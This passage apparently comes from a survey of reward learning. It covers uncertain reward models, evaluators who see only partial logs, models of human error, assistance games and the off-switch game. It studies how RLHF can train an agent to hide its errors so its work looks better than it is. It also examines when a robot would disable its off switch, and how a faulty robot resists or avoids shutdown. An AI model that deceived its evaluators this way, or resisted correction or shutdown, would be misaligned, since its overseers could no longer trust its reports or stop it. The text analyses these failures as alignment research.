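Most of the gain comes from any good estimate of uncertainty, and the new method adds a little more. These figures measure how well the model predicts ratings. The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better-aligned language models, but the paper reports no results from training a language model with the method. The held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so the ranges may be too narrow for the unusual answers that optimisation produces. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty about the reward into language model training, using ensembles or prompts.

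### When evaluators see only part of the work

Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty that these methods measure, but it does not help if the labelers cannot see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only a log of an agent's work. She forms a belief about what happened and compares logs by the total reward she expects given that belief. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it trains the agent to produce work that looks good to her.

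One of their examples is an agent that has to install software. It can run the installer normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or skip the job. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −2, a failure with the error suppressed −5, and skipping 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are suppressed. Running the installer normally is then worth 2 points on average, and suppressing errors is worth 0.5.

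If the log does not mention the software, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the job or suppressed an error. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it suppressed an error, she values that log at −1, which is better than the −2 for a visible failure. She therefore estimates that suppressing errors is worth 2.5 points on average, so RLHF trains the agent to do it. If she put the chance above 40%, the agent would learn to leave the errors visible.

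Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and she overestimates its results by more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real reward to keep her from underestimating its results. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical evaluator assumes the agent skipped it. The agent therefore learns to print a long log that she would rather not read.

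They prove that, under some assumptions, these are the only ways RLHF can go wrong. Suppose that what happened fully determines the log, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. If the policy it favours is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look optimal to the evaluator, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

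A system that knows how the evaluator forms her beliefs can sometimes undo the damage. It looks for a reward that would explain her choices given what she saw. This determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Γ converts a reward function into totals for all possible trajectories, and the matrix B converts those into the totals she expects after seeing each log. The condition means that any change to the reward other than adding a constant would change some of her answers.

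The installation example fails this test. She sees the same log after every success, whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her answers fit a reward of 6 for both just as well as a reward of 12 with suppression and 0 without it. A system that settled on the second reward would suppress errors even with a perfect model of her beliefs. The example with the silent success passes the test, so her feedback is enough there.

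Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with two settings each. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four cases, while the version that modelled the evaluator's limited view found it in three. In one of those three, the theory left the reward ambiguous, and they attributed the success to luck.

They also prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. But people do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so modeling their expectations about the few features that matter to them may be more realistic. Other options are to let evaluators question the agent, or to pay for a complete view of some of the work.

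### Combining several kinds of feedback

If the errors in different pieces of feedback are independent, a system can multiply their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues did with separate rewards. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with an error-free stated reward, correction and comparison for a robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. The stated reward worked in two training environments, but many other rewards fitted it equally well and led to poor movements in two new ones. After one correction, given as an improved trajectory, and one comparison, all the rewards that still fitted the feedback produced the right behaviour in all four environments.

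MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, extends the idea to neural networks and to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. One network estimates the mean and variance of the reward in each situation, and each kind of feedback has its own error model. Training maximises the likelihood of all the feedback together, so nobody has to choose how much weight to give each kind. Averaging separately trained rewards worked less well, scoring 59.9 on a simulated lunar lander compared with 93.5 for MAVRL, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

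In the main experiments, each kind of feedback came in a fixed amount, so the system received far more feedback when it used all four. Baur and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the same total number of feedback items for every combination, 64 for the grids and 256 for the lander. The last column of the table gives the original result.

| Task | Best single kind | Best pair | All four | All four, larger budget |
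|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations, ratings) | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations, ratings) | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons, ratings) | 46.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations, ratings) | 112.4 | 93.5 |

On the grids, much of the apparent benefit of using all four kinds of feedback came from the larger amount of feedback, and two well-chosen kinds did better than all four. On two other control tasks, nearly every combination scored close to 100.

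The comparison is rough. Averages on the grids had standard errors of up to about 12 points, and picking the best of six pairs after seeing the results overstates how well pairs perform. An automatic search also chose how to divide each budget by checking performance on the true reward, which a designer could not do. Because the budget counts items, a full demonstration uses no more of the budget than a single comparison, regardless of the effort each takes.

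Combining several kinds of feedback helped more when some of the feedback was bad. Using the larger budgets again, Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback much noisier than the system assumed, or changed how readily the supervisor stopped the agent. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, a system with all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were faulty, while systems that relied only on the faulty kind kept between 10% and 79%.

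Faulty demonstrations were the exception, cutting the combined system's score from 100 to 38.1 on the cliff grid and to 50.0 on the sparse-reward grid, about as low as when all four kinds were faulty. This is probably because the system assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator and so treated every careless step as strong evidence.

A program generated all this feedback and added errors to each kind separately, but a person who has overlooked lava may overlook it in every kind of feedback she gives.

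## When the assumed model of human error is wrong

In the lava example, the designer states reward A. With an accuracy parameter of β = 1, the robot still gives a probability of 0.20 to reward C, under which grass is no worse than dirt. With β = 5, the robot assumes that a designer who intended C would state A less than 1% of the time, so the probability of C falls to about 0.007. If she intended C and stated A by mistake, the robot has almost ruled out the correct reward.

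Such slips can be common. If β is really 1, a designer who intends C states A 21% of the time. Suppose the robot reaches a field that it can cross in 4 steps on grass or go round in 7 steps on dirt. The grass route scores −8 under A and B and −4 under C, while the dirt route always scores −7. The robot takes the dirt route whichever of the two values of β it assumes. But a correct answer about whether the designer minds grass is worth 0.6 points to a robot that gives C a probability of 0.20, and only 0.02 points to the overconfident robot. If asking a question deducts 0.1 points, the overconfident robot won't ask, so it won't discover its mistake.

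Setting β too low does less damage. At β = 0.1, the probability of C falls only from 0.33 to 0.32, so the robot ignores much of what she told it and asks unnecessary questions.

Further statements can correct the error caused by a β that is too high, as long as the designer's slips are independent. If she states C for a second, similar map, the robot with β = 5 raises the probability of C from 0.007 to 0.66, when the right figure is 0.48. It overreacts in both directions, but enough statements would lead it to C. This doesn't work if she makes the same mistake every time. After three statements of A, the probability of C falls to 0.06 even at β = 1, and no positive value of β makes a statement of A evidence for C.

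### Separating what people want from how they err

The robot can't learn β just by watching the designer. The error model multiplies β by the intended weights, so what she is likely to write depends only on their product. A designer with β = 1 who subtracts 1 point for dirt and 2 for grass is as likely to write any given reward as one with β = 5 who subtracts 0.2 and 0.4. A designer with β = −1 who adds 1 point for dirt and 2 for grass is also just as likely to write it, because a negative β means she tends to write rewards that lead to the behaviour she wants least. The robot rules out this last designer only because it assumes that β is positive.

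Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). They assume the robot already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more.

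Suppose she always walks round the grass. All of these explanations predict exactly what she does:

- She dislikes grass and plans well.
- She loves grass and plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She gets 1 point for each action she actually takes and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
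- She loses 1 point for each action she actually takes, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Since the planner can be any function, every possible reward function fits the human's behavior when paired with some planner. A robot that can't choose among these reward functions can guarantee very little. If it must pick one of two routes, each worth anything from −1 to 1, the wrong choice could lose it 2 points. Tossing a coin limits its expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

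The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The explanation in which she wants nothing adds only a few lines to that program, so it is nearly the shortest possible. The two that score her own actions are nearly as short. Turning "dislikes grass, plans well" into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those either.

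A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but label this a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the realistic explanation. They therefore restrict the result to languages that express a few basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

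Even a sensible act can come from opposite motives. In another of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could see whether she was relying on the cards or on her opponent's confidence could tell which motive she had, but only by knowing what each part of her reasoning represented.

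People make such judgements about each other constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions, and write that their result is "no reason for despair", because with a few modest ones, data might be enough to determine the rest. Writing a reward is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to stated rewards too. Collaborative reward design assumes that the designer means well, and it could not work without some assumption of this kind.

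### Learning biases from data

A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. A robot that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have the system learn such biases instead of listing them in advance.

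One way around the impossibility result is to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is combined with a second assumption, either that her goals in some tasks are already known or that she is close to optimal.

A neural network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. If the rewards on some maps are known, the system trains the network on those maps. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its reward estimates for the other maps until the predictions match the person's behaviour. If no rewards are known, the system first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the reward estimates together.

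Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14 × 14 grids with 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

| How the system models the demonstrator | All 12 | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
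|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumes she is noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns her planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learns her planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Assumes she is optimal, exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The first four rows use a neural network as the planner. Among these, learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. The last row uses an exact planning calculation. Without noise, it did better than any of the neural networks for the optimal demonstrator and all five biased ones, even though its assumption was wrong for the biased ones. The networks' inaccuracy therefore hurt performance more than the wrong assumption did. With noise, though, the exact planner was unreliable.

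When Shah and colleagues gave the system no known rewards and skipped the initial training on an optimal planner, the robot earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The impossibility result predicts this sort of failure. Every condition used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than a designer is likely to give. These findings are from 2019, when Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make the approach more practical.

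### Biases can inform as well as mislead

Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a café that is worth 2 points to her. A café farther away is worth either 1 point or 6, with equal probability, but she plans only a few steps ahead and never considers it, so her choice is no evidence about its value. A robot that assumes she compared the two cafés, with β = 1, lowers the probability that the farther one is worth 6 points from 50% to 2%. If it is worth 6, the robot would have done better to ignore her choice.

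Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each of which changed one part of the equation for optimal planning. Optimism, for example, makes a person overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and short-sightedness shortens the planning horizon. With many of these biases, when the system wrongly assumed that the person was noisily rational, its inference could be worse than keeping the starting probabilities.

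When the system knew the bias exactly, the same irrationality often helped it infer the reward. In small random environments, with 30 steps of observed behaviour, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at its most informative setting, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, and one who planned seven steps ahead revealed less than 0.01. The far-sighted driver revealed less because she merged between two other cars under all four rewards, while the short-sighted driver did so only under some of them and left the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed.

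Random noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two routes, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A noisy person takes it more often when the difference is larger, so the robot can estimate the difference with enough observations. But the robot has to know β, since changing β has the same effect on her choices as scaling the reward.

It is hard to know exactly how someone errs, but in many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a system that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing one form of short-sightedness with another also did less harm than assuming noisy rationality. A system needs a precise model, however, to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers can't assign a real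 person a single bias and don't know a real person's true reward, which they would need to check the inference.

### Is she teaching or just acting?

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may choose her actions to teach it. Suppose a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is fine too. If grass is fine, a person going about her business walks on each equally often, but a person who wants to teach the robot always walks on the grass. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, the probability it gives to grass being fine falls to 33% if it assumes she is going about her business, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. If it wrongly assumes she is teaching, it may become certain that grass is not fine when it is.

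This example comes from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, though the 50% starting chance is added here. They prove that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is never the better error to make. Let H₀ be a person who simply acts and H₁ one who teaches, and let R₀ and R₁ be the robots that expect each of them. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

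U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because we assume that teaching improves on ordinary behaviour when the robot is R₀. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to someone who simply acts. The proof therefore assumes that the robot models each kind of person correctly and that people's teaching helps.

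Real people may not meet these assumptions, so Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Participants walked across a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants were told only about their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. Consistent with the theorem, a robot designed to learn from teaching did significantly worse with people who were only trying to score points than a literal robot did with people who were teaching.

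The literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The model of teaching was a leading one from cognitive science, already fitted to these data. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which does more harm to the robot that expects teaching than to the literal robot, and they found some evidence for this. Having the robot estimate each person's tendency to teach made no difference. They also show that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about what those people want.

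Inverse reward design assumes the designer writes her reward for a robot that will take it literally. These results suggest this is the safer assumption, although they come from demonstrations rather than written rewards.

### Missing options and missing rewards

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a workshop paper by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), gives the example of a shop that sells a cheap bag of peanuts in dull packaging and a smaller, more expensive one in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. If a robot wrongly assumes that she was choosing between the two bags, it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

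The same can happen with a stated reward. On the map where the robot can cross lava in one step or go around it in three, suppose the designer's form for stating her reward has no field for lava. She can then state only A or C. Both lead across the lava, so the robot should learn nothing from her choice and keep the probability of B at 0.40. If the robot thinks she could have stated B, it lowers that probability to 0.13 when she states A.

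Freedman and colleagues used grid worlds with lava to measure how much a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a person could have demonstrated. They gave a simulated person and a robot different lists of these routes, and compared the robot's results with those of a robot that had the right list. The median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs often did not change enough to alter its behaviour. By far the largest losses came when the best route was on the robot's list but not on the person's, and the person's list had other routes that the robot's lacked. In the worst case, the robot mistakes her choice for the available route that is worst under her true reward, and learns the opposite of what she wants.

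They also prove that some errors cancel out on average. If the designer would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, then its gain from one mistake offsets its loss from the other.

Real misunderstandings are less balanced. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot treated the goal as one source of reward among several, so it assumed she could have stopped elsewhere. Her route crossed lava, while a route that only the robot had considered avoided it completely. The robot drew badly wrong conclusions and scored 0.666 points lower than a robot that knew her real options.

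If the designer picks an option that the robot's model rules out, the robot has clear proof that the model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

An intended reward that is missing from the robot's candidates is harder to notice. Suppose the designer wants to avoid mud, which isn't among the robot's features. On each of ten maps, she chooses between a dirt route, which scores 1 point higher under A, and a grass route, which scores 1 point higher under C. She takes the dirt on the six maps where the grass is muddy and the grass on the other four. With β fixed at 5, the robot calculates that A is about 22,000 times as likely as C, although neither is right.

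A robot that also estimates β can notice that something is wrong. Under reward A, her ten choices are about 620,000 times more likely with β = 0.4 than with β = 5. At β = 0.4, A is only 2.2 times as likely as C, so the robot stays unsure which is right. A low estimate of β means either that she is careless or that the candidate rewards leave out something she cares about. Showing her the same maps again would help tell these apart, since she would often change her answers if she were careless but not if she minded mud. But if all the grass is muddy, her choices fit A perfectly, and the robot has no sign that anything is missing.

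### What further data cannot settle

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 try to state such limits as theorems. None lists a journal or conference that has accepted it, so peer reviewers may not have checked the proofs.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, which describes itself as a working paper, considers feedback that is biased on a fraction α of cases. There are two possible worlds, and their rewards differ only on those cases. In one world, people's answers there favour the better option with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. Let γ be the average loss from following the best policy for the wrong world. After n queries, the expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

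(γ / 4) · exp(−n α κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

With α = 1% and ε = 0.1, this is still 11% of γ after 1,000 queries. Gaikwad also claims that if something marked the biased cases, a learner could reduce the expected loss to η with at most ln(γ/η) / (2αε²) queries. For the same α and ε, it would need at most about 11,500 queries to reach a tenth of γ.

The claim about marked cases has a flaw. Suppose there are two options, X and Y, and X is better in one world and Y in the other. In the first world, people pick X 60% of the time. In the second, they pick Y, the better option, only 40% of the time, so they again pick X 60% of the time. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, however many answers it sees. This is the same ambiguity as with the reversed reward and the reversed planner. The lower bound remains true but understates the problem, and the upper bound doesn't follow. The learner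 would have to know the direction of the bias as well as where it occurs. The paper outlines experiments but reports no results.

People may also err because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user is still exploring genres. The paper assumes that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. A system that always predicts that her favourite is whatever she chose last then loses at most 1 + f(T) over T choices, where f(T) bounds her own total regret. If f(T) is √T, the system loses at most 101 points over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice. If she chooses in several different situations, the bound is the number of situations plus f(T).

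The system learns her favourite this way, but not how much she likes everything else, because a person who settles on thrillers stops providing evidence about comedies. For any method of estimating the full reward, there is some learner of this kind for which the total error grows in proportion to T. The error matters when the system has to act somewhere new, where her favourite may not be available. If she instead keeps choosing noisily, with odds that come to reflect the true rewards, the system can estimate the rewards from how often she picks each option. Several related guarantees in the paper are still conjectures.

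Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only her choices. If she has confirmation bias, she tends to dismiss failures of an option she already believes in. They prove that, under conditions on her starting beliefs, she may get stuck on a worse option forever. If she does, her average regret doesn't shrink to zero, so the guarantee for learners doesn't apply.

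A simpler bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone, no matter how many are observed. Suppose a user mistakes 20% of failures for successes, and her two options succeed 50% and 25% of the time. She sees success rates of 60% and 40%, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed at those rates.

To detect confirmation bias, Biechy and colleagues propose that the observer make the user choose one option repeatedly and make it fail each time. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased one dismisses the failures and sticks with it. They prove that the observer can identify the bias with any chosen error rate after a finite number of forced failures, which it can calculate in advance.

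The proof requires the user to start out very confident in the option. With one plausible setting of the bias and an error rate of 10%, her belief has to be as strong as if she had seen about 60 successes and one failure. An unbiased user with that belief would need about 60 forced failures to lower her estimate to one half. The observer also has to know her beliefs and the form of the bias. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on her beliefs, and it is an open question whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias.

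Better-chosen environments reduce a different kind of ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the system choose the environment for each round of demonstrations from a fixed set. It first tries each environment in turn, then picks the one with the most information left to gain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

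The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator's choices follow a noise model whose accuracy parameter the system knows. If the noise model is wrong, the loss has an extra term proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed behaviour. In environments outside the set, another error can remain no matter how many demonstrations she gives or how well she performs them. This can happen with lava, for example, if no environment in the set contains any.

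## When to ask, obey or overrule the human

A designer cannot rule out all these errors in advance, so she will want to correct the robot or switch it off while it is working. Whether the robot has a reason to let her depends on what it expects to learn from her. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and a robot share one reward that only the person knows.

### Reward design as one move in a longer game

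*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of an assistance game. It is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot, in which the next state depends on what both of them do. The intended reward is drawn from a set of possible rewards, with probabilities that both players know, but only the person sees which one was drawn. At every step, both players see the state, act, watch each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her some instead of getting coffee for itself.

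Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but it treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person chooses her actions knowing that the robot learns from them, so she has a reason to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is working alone infers only that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that recognizes this as a hint makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

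The designer's moves in such a game include writing a reward, answering a query, revising the reward after an edge case and pressing the off switch. Inverse reward design covers a game with two moves, in which the designer states a reward and the robot then acts on it. In a longer game, she could start with a rough statement, watch what the robot does and correct it. The robot could act more cautiously at first because it expects corrections.

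In theory, the best strategy may be trivial. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the person could transmit the reward's parameters at the start, and both players would then optimise a known reward. The definition leaves out how she could efficiently communicate what she wants, which is the hard part.

Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a planning problem for a single coordinator, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior. But at each step the coordinator has to choose a rule that specifies the person's action under every possible reward. With 10 rewards and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or about 9.8 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed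 this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows the reward and everything the robot knows. The method also works for people who make mistakes.

### When is an off switch worth keeping?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest game in which a person can stop a robot. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the robot off; or it can switch itself off, which earns 0 points.

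Suppose Alice's robot has found a shortcut that is worth 10 points to her with probability 0.6 and −10 points otherwise. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits and Alice always decides correctly, she allows the good shortcut and stops the bad one, which yields 6. If she decides wrongly with probability p in either case, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

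The robot should therefore wait only if p is below 0.4. If further evidence makes the robot 95% sure that the shortcut is good, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10p, so the threshold falls to 0.05. In both cases the threshold equals the probability that the shortcut is bad, so the robot defers to Alice only if she is less likely to decide wrongly than it is to be wrong by going ahead.

Her decision is useful to the robot because it depends on whether the shortcut is good. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would yield only 1 point, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch.

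Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, only a perfectly rational person is worth waiting for. When the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

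Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(override).

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, and π′ is how fast π rises as the action gets better. P(override) is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she doesn't override it at random, and the second is what it would lose if she did.

Even if the human never errs, the robot may gain very little by waiting for her decision. When the robot's estimate of an action's value has a mean of 2 points, the gain Δ is about 3.07 points if the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.0085 if it is 1. If waiting takes time worth 0.01 points, the more confident robot will not wait.

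To model people who err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the usual error model, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With an accuracy parameter of β = 0.1, Alice would misjudge a shortcut worth plus or minus 10 points 27% of the time, and one worth plus or minus 100 points less than 0.01% of the time. A robot with this model defers more readily in important decisions, which makes sense only if people judge those decisions better.

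Some people should not be given an off switch. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot earned most when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one that asks too often to be of any use.

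In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person first sends the robot information about her preferences, and the robot estimates them with a machine learning model. If she is fallible, the robot can leave its off switch alone only if that model retains some uncertainty. Standard RLHF discards this uncertainty because it keeps only the best-fitting scores. The analysis assumes that both players know the robot's starting probabilities, which is unlikely in practice.

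### A robot that has finished learning

The falling threshold underlies an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it expects to learn something, so once it has learned all it thinks it can, it has no reason to listen. At 99.9% confidence, it would wait only for a person who makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand.

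If the robot's confidence is justified, Alice should want this. If she errs 10% of the time, a robot that is rightly 95% sure earns 9 points by acting and 8.5 by waiting. "The Off-Switch Game" accepts this consequence and uses the toddler as its example.

But suppose the robot is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%. It still acts, and earns 2 points where waiting would have earned 5. It can't detect the mistake from its own beliefs, because under those beliefs, acting is better. So a robot that is correctable only because it is uncertain stops being correctable when it becomes overconfident, which is when it most needs correcting.

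Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers must represent uncertainty accurately. They also note that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a fact that she has. For example, Alice may know that a bridge on the shortcut has collapsed. The robot then has a reason to listen to her even after it has learned her reward, but it will still go ahead if it trusts its own map more than her judgement. A robot that expects her wants to change could also never finish learning them, but the standard definition keeps them fixed.

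They also concede that, in their game, the person is the only source of information about the reward. Suppose the robot, still at 60%, could run its own test that is wrong 5% of the time. Disabling the switch, running the test and following the result yields 5.5 points, while deferring to Alice, who errs 10% of the time, yields 5. The robot's uncertainty would then give it a reason to investigate, but not to stay under her control while it does.

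### When the error is in the robot's own reward

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to a bad employee crafty enough to keep the company from firing him.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which a programming error makes a robot incorrigible even though it is learning from a person. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2. Half the time, the risky action also does 52 points of damage, so it is worth −50. The person knows whether the damage will occur and tells the robot which action to take. But 10% of robots have a sign error and count the damage as a benefit. A faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54 points, so it takes that action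 regardless of her order. The damage therefore occurs in at least 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No game can earn more than 2 points, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. Under the faulty reward, no sensible person would ever order a shutdown, so the robot treats the order as one of the mistakes it assumes people make less than 1% of the time.

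If the programmers force the robot to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. Working robots earn 1 point and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the places where the command works, since a faulty robot will then do so. Carey tries two remedies:

- **A large reward for shutting down.** Working robots now shut down as well, so nobody gets anything done.
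- **Utility indifference**, an idea from Stuart Armstrong. The robot gets as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Trifles then decide what it does. If avoiding the shutdown command costs a little, the robot leaves it alone. If avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts, it does so.

The off-switch theorems assume that the robot has the correct posterior, so they do not cover these games. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed, so the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

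A defender of assistance games could answer that the robot was not uncertain enough. If it had assigned even a 10% chance to having the sign wrong, the order to take the safe action would have made it more than 90% sure that the risky action was harmful, and it would have obeyed. Carey responds that a designer would have to anticipate every error that could matter, including errors in the starting probabilities and in how the robot classifies actions, and that reasoning over all of them is intractable. Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify, and a robot that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it. Carey suggests that such a robot could be described as a player in an assistance game but does not supply one.

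### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same choice for ordinary orders. At every step, a simulated person gives a robot an order, which it can follow or ignore. Her orders are noisy evidence of a fixed set of reward weights. The paper measures obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

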